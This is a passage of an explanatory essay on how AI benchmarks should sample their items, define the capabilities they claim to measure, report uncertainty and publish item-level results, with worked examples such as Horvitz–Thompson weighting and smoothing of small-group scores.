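More often, human reviewers see conversations that somebody complained about, that a filter flagged or that they happened to notice. Outside researchers usually depend on users who agree to share their conversations, and those users may share a chat about a holiday but withhold one about a divorce.

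Collecting more conversations doesn't fix this bias, as Kawano and colleagues showed with biased samples of user ratings. They add that researchers can't check a correction for the bias using the sampled ratings alone. For example, if people withhold their most personal chats, the remaining chats don't show how well the model handled those.

Even a perfect sample of people's requests describes only current use. People stop asking for things that a model does badly, and many haven't yet tried it on things it does well. A benchmark made from their requests could therefore overstate how well a model would do the work they might want to give it. One advantage of a list of occupations is that it doesn't depend on current use, and Patwardhan and colleagues wanted GDPval to include areas where few people use AI so far.

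### Programs that generate items

A program can draw items from a distribution that its author specifies exactly, such as 70% sums with easy numbers and 30% with awkward ones. Every possible item then has a known probability of selection. A reader who thinks the mix should be half and half can change one setting and rerun the test.

The population is still limited to what the program can write, and the program can introduce unintended patterns, as when GSM-Symbolic produced larger numbers than the problems it imitated. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* (2026) describes a subtler case in bAbI, a set of program-generated puzzles, one part of which is supposed to test basic deduction. A typical item lists several facts, such as that wolves are afraid of mice and that Emily is a wolf, followed by a question about what Emily is afraid of.

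The researchers grouped these items by which models tended to get them right, and the groups largely matched the correct answers. All 240 items with the answer "sheep" formed one group, and 326 of the 332 items with the answer "wolf" fell into another. Models apparently differed in which animals they were inclined to name, as well as in how well they could deduce. Drawing more items at random from the same program wouldn't have helped, because it would have kept producing the same few answers.

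Programs that generate test items work best for skills with exact rules, such as arithmetic. Nobody can yet write down the distribution of questions that people might reasonably ask a divorce lawyer. A public generator also gives developers unlimited practice material.

### Drawing items by chance

Once a designer has a list, Kawano and colleagues recommend drawing a probability sample from it, particularly for evaluations that report separate results for different groups of items. The items needn't all have the same chance of selection. Suppose a company has 10,000 conversations, 1,000 of which led to complaints, and can review only 200. It draws 100 at random from those that led to complaints and 100 from the rest. Reviewers find faults in 40 of the conversations with complaints and 5 of the others, or 22.5% of the sample.

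That figure is far too high because the company deliberately reviewed more complaints. The *Horvitz–Thompson estimator* corrects for this:

estimate = (1/N) × Σ (result / probability of selection)

N is the number of conversations on the list, and the sum runs over those reviewed. Each complaint had a 1 in 10 chance of selection, so each one reviewed stands for 10 conversations, while each of the other reviewed conversations stands for 90. The estimated number of faulty conversations is 40 × 10 + 5 × 90 = 850, or 8.5%. The company can review a larger share of rare or worrying cases without distorting the total. Unlike weights estimated for a pile of old exams, these are exact because the company chose them.

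A random sample also makes an AI judge more useful. In another invented example, the judge marks all 10,000 conversations and finds faults in 12%. People then check a simple random sample of 200 and find faults in 8%, while the judge found faults in 11% of the same sample. The judge seems to overcount by 3 points, so the company can lower the overall figure from 12% to 9%. This correction works because the random sample fairly represents the judge's mistakes on the rest of the conversations. If the judge is reasonably accurate, the corrected figure will also be more precise than the 8% from the human checks alone.

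Some researchers instead select a small set of items that best predicted the full scores of earlier models. Kawano and colleagues cite a 2025 comparison in which no method of selecting these items consistently beat a random subset when the new model was more accurate than the earlier ones. This is a serious weakness because people mostly run benchmarks on new models, which they hope are better.

Random sampling still leaves the problem of small groups, such as GDPval's occupations. Kawano and colleagues deal with it by *smoothing*, which pulls a noisy score towards a prediction based on the other groups:

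smoothed score = γ × own score + (1 − γ) × predicted score

γ = σ² / (σ² + d)

d is the variance of the chance error in the group's own score, and σ² is the variance of the real differences between groups that the prediction doesn't account for. Suppose a model scores 40% on one occupation, the prediction is 50%, and occupations typically differ from their predictions by 9 points. With 30 items, the chance error is also about 9 points, so γ is about 0.5 and the smoothed score is 45%. With five items, γ falls to about 0.14 and the smoothed score is almost 49%.

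Smoothing made the estimates more accurate on both datasets that Kawano and colleagues tested, one of benchmark results and one of user-rated conversations. But if the model is unusually bad at one occupation, smoothing will partly hide that, so a firm in that profession would do better to pay for more items.

### Stating what a test leaves out

Even with a good sample, designers still have to decide what to call the capability they are measuring. Bean and colleagues begin their checklist by asking benchmark authors to define the construct precisely, state its scope and exclusions, and measure any components separately. By this standard, GDPval's designers might describe it as a test of "producing finished digital work from complete instructions". That description is clumsier than "professional work", but readers would be unlikely to think it includes managing a team.

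Benchmark authors can also stop other abilities from affecting the score. If a reasoning test depends on certain facts, Bean and colleagues suggest first testing whether the model knows them and adjusting its score. If the answer has to be in a strict format, the model could have several tries. For GSM8K, they would let a model answer with an expression, which the scoring software would calculate. In the problem about Natalia's clips, a model could write 48 + 48/2 for full marks without calculating the total.

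Separate scores for components can reveal problems that an average hides. Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026) divides the reliability of AI agents into four components: whether an agent behaves consistently, handles changed conditions, predicts when it is likely to fail, and avoids serious harm when it does. The Princeton researchers tested 14 leading models from early 2024 to late 2025 and found that accuracy rose steadily, but a combined measure of the first three components improved only marginally.

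For example, two agents could each succeed 70% of the time. If one always fails at the same tasks, its owner can give those tasks to a person, but if the other fails at different tasks each time, somebody has to check all of its work.

The right components to report aren't always obvious. The researchers who examined bAbI also analysed MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU with questions from many academic subjects, and found that the main differences between models cut across those subjects. One dimension seemed to reflect multi-step calculation, and another the recall of specialised facts. These labels are tentative, since GPT-5 proposed them after reading 100 items for each dimension and the researchers then revised them. Still, a buyer might learn more from scores for calculation and recall than from scores for physics and psychology.

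The easiest improvement is to narrow the claim. NIST complains that people unjustifiably generalise some AI results beyond the test setting. A developer can avoid this by writing that its model solves 95% of a set of grade-school word problems, and leaving out the word "reasoning". But many readers care about reasoning, not grade-school word problems, and to tell them about it, the developer needs a theory of how solving these problems relates to reasoning.

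### A network for "reasoning"

Cronbach and Meehl's nomological network is a theory of this kind. It describes how a construct relates to other constructs and to observable results. Freiesleben uses reasoning as an example to show how benchmark designers could build one.

1. Before writing any items, they specify the network. They could start from the reasoning tasks in the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, such as continuing sequences, and add that reasoning should rise with working memory and be unrelated to emotional intelligence.
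2. They make a benchmark for each task. One item could be 1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8, 13, with 21 as the correct next number. If another team independently makes a good benchmark of sequences, the two sets of scores should agree closely.
3. They combine the task scores into a reasoning score, calculate it for many models and check whether it relates to the other constructs as expected.
4. If it doesn't, they revise either the benchmarks or the network.

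The fourth step is the hardest. Freiesleben notes that some studies suggest language models may do very well on reasoning and very badly on working memory. Perhaps the tests are poor, or perhaps the two abilities aren't connected in models as they are in people. The scores alone can't show which explanation is right. He would usually suspect the benchmarks first, because AI researchers are only beginning to validate them properly.

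That is sensible, but it also allows a team to keep replacing benchmarks until the theory passes. Publishing the network and the planned checks in advance would make this harder. In a sample of large and small models, the general factor would also make the predicted link with working memory easy to confirm and the predicted independence from emotional intelligence likely to fail. A fair check would compare models of similar general ability.

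Freiesleben's example includes no scores, so it shows what a validated reasoning benchmark would involve but not whether anyone could produce one. Still, two authors who disagree about "reasoning" could already compare their networks to find exactly where they differ, for instance over whether reasoning includes working memory.

### Does the ability have to exist?

In 2004, the psychologist Denny Borsboom and two colleagues rejected the idea that correlations could make a test valid, because they thought the attribute it measures had to exist and cause the scores. A thermometer meets this standard because heat makes the liquid inside it expand. According to Freiesleben, Borsboom objects that networks give a word a meaning without showing that it refers to anything real.

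This complaint applies with some force to AI. A set of scores could fit a network perfectly because they all depended on the model's size or on how much relevant text its developers had collected. Evidence from inside the model would be more convincing. If disabling one component made a model much worse at sequences, syllogisms and planning but left its factual recall intact, a realist could reasonably say that the component had something to do with reasoning. So far, according to Freiesleben, researchers who study models' internals have mainly found mechanisms for narrower things, such as addition or the concept of the Golden Gate Bridge.

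A strict realist might conclude that nobody should claim to measure reasoning in language models. Freiesleben finds this too restrictive, since words like "reasoning" help people describe and predict what models do. He also argues that a real cause behind the scores should produce systematic correlations. On either view, scores that fail to correlate as the theory predicts are a warning. The two views disagree about what a benchmark has shown when its scores do correlate as predicted. The realists have a point here, because such correlations support predictions about a model's behaviour better than they support claims about how it thinks.

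### What authors should report

Bean and colleagues wrote their checklist for people who build benchmarks. They suggest that authors publish the completed checklist as an appendix and explain any item they skip. Two other sets of guidance are mainly for people who use benchmarks.

NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* announced a first draft of voluntary guidelines, NIST AI 800-2, in January 2026 and invited comments until the end of March. NIST's list of related news showed no final version in early December, although the list may be incomplete. *Guidelines for Empirical Studies in Software Engineering involving Large Language Models* (Baltes, Angermeir and colleagues, 2025), written by 22 software-engineering researchers, separates what authors must do from what they should do. It also provides a reporting checklist and advice for reviewers, and was last revised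 in June 2026.

| | On sampling | On definitions |
|---|---|---|
| Bean and colleagues | How the items represent the task; checks on their quality; sample size; the strengths and faults of any reused dataset | Definition, scope and exclusions; separate results for components; why the tasks fit the definition |
| NIST AI 800-2 draft | Uncertainty from the choice of items; item-level results as well as averages | Purpose of the evaluation; a benchmark that suits it; suitably qualified claims |
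| Baltes and colleagues | Suitable benchmarks, baselines and metrics, with statistical tests where they apply | Limitations, and what the authors did about them |

The entries for the draft follow the Princeton comment, which discusses the draft practice by practice. Baltes and colleagues prefer established benchmarks. Reusing them makes studies easier to compare but could also keep old convenience samples in use.

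International guidance largely omits how to sample items and define capabilities. NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document in July that explicitly excludes how evaluators should build their own evaluations and interpret the results.

There is much more evidence of poor reporting than of compliance. Only 16% of the benchmarks that Bean and colleagues reviewed used uncertainty estimates or statistical tests to compare results. Baltes and colleagues cite a study of 85 software-engineering papers from 2024, 18 of which used OpenAI models and supplied supporting materials. Five of those 18 had materials complete enough to run, and none of the five fully reproduced the original results. Another team found at least one pitfall specific to language models in each of 72 papers. The papers discussed only 15.7% of these pitfalls.

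All of this work came before the guidelines, so it shows that authors needed them but not whether they follow them. Nobody seems to have counted how many benchmark papers now include a completed checklist. Such a count would also need care. Reviewers in the original study often disagreed about whether a paper had defined its construct, so an author could tick that box in good faith and a reader could still find no definition.

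### Publishing every answer

Readers wouldn't have to rely on checklists if they could see how each model answered each item. *AI Evaluation Should Require Standardized Item-Level Data Releases* argues that evaluators should publish these responses by default, along with the items, test conditions and scores. To show that this is feasible, the researchers built OpenEval, a repository of more than 10.7 million responses from 444 models to over 160,000 items.

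One simple check is an item's discrimination, here calculated as

r = correlation between the score on this item and the total score on all the others

The researchers examined 567 MMLU items using the results of 66 models. One item had a discrimination of 0.84, so models that did well on the rest of the test usually got it right. Some other items had discriminations close to zero or negative, and some models that did well on the rest of the test did worse on them than weaker models. Somebody has to read such an item to find out whether the answer key is wrong or the item tests a legitimate skill that the other items neglect. In the second case, deleting the item would narrow the construct.

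Item-level results can also partly make up for bad sampling. A law firm could calculate a score from only the items that resemble its own work, without running the models again. That score still wouldn't cover the kinds of items that the benchmark left out.

The main objection to publishing items is that it makes them easier to train on. The researchers reply that developers could use the published lists to filter the items out of their training data, and that evaluators could delay publication or restrict access. Delaying or restricting access is the stronger reply, because filtering depends on the developer's goodwill. For a private benchmark, evaluators could also withhold each item's text and publish only its number, a description of its type and each model's score on it. Outsiders could still calculate the item's discrimination and do some reweighting, but they couldn't look for wrong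 answer keys.

Publishing the responses also takes work, but any benchmark run already produces them, so most of the extra effort goes into converting and checking the files. Shared software can do part of that.

### Costs and risks

Representative items can take a long time to mark. For each model, OpenAI collected three outputs on each of the 220 public GDPval items and had three professionals judge each output, which makes 1,980 comparisons. Each comparison took more than an hour on average, so if each covered only one model, marking a model's work would take one person about a year full-time. OpenAI's automated grader agreed with the professionals 66% of the time, compared with 71% agreement among the professionals, but Patwardhan and colleagues don't consider it a full substitute.

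Better sampling can sometimes save money. Kawano and colleagues report that running one model on HELM, a large collection of benchmarks, could cost $9,337 in fees. Running it on a random subset of the items would cost a fraction of that and give a less precise estimate of its score, with a valid margin of error. Random selection doesn't make the items cheaper to write, though.

Careful work also takes time, and new models come out every few months. GDPval's 1,320 items had an average of five human reviews each, or roughly 6,600 in total. A team that needs a quick answer about a new risk may have good reason to use whatever items it can find. It should say so and avoid describing the result as a measure of the whole risk.

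Better methods could make scores look more exact than they are. A random sample from a narrow list produces a valid margin of error, but only for that list. Similarly, a "reasoning score" of 83.4 that combines sequences, syllogisms and planning would look more scientific than a report that a model solved 83% of the syllogisms. Yet the combined score would depend on weights from a theory of human minds, and other defensible weights might change the order of the models. Publishing the component scores would let readers try other weights.

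Settling on a definition too early is also risky. Once a popular benchmark has a fixed definition of reasoning, developers will train models to meet it. A network borrowed from human psychology may well need revising for language models, but each revision would interrupt the series of scores, and frequent revisions would make scores from different years impossible to compare. A reasonable compromise is to fix the narrow definitions and leave the broad one open. A test of continuing number sequences could keep the same definition for ten years while researchers argue about how much it should count towards reasoning.
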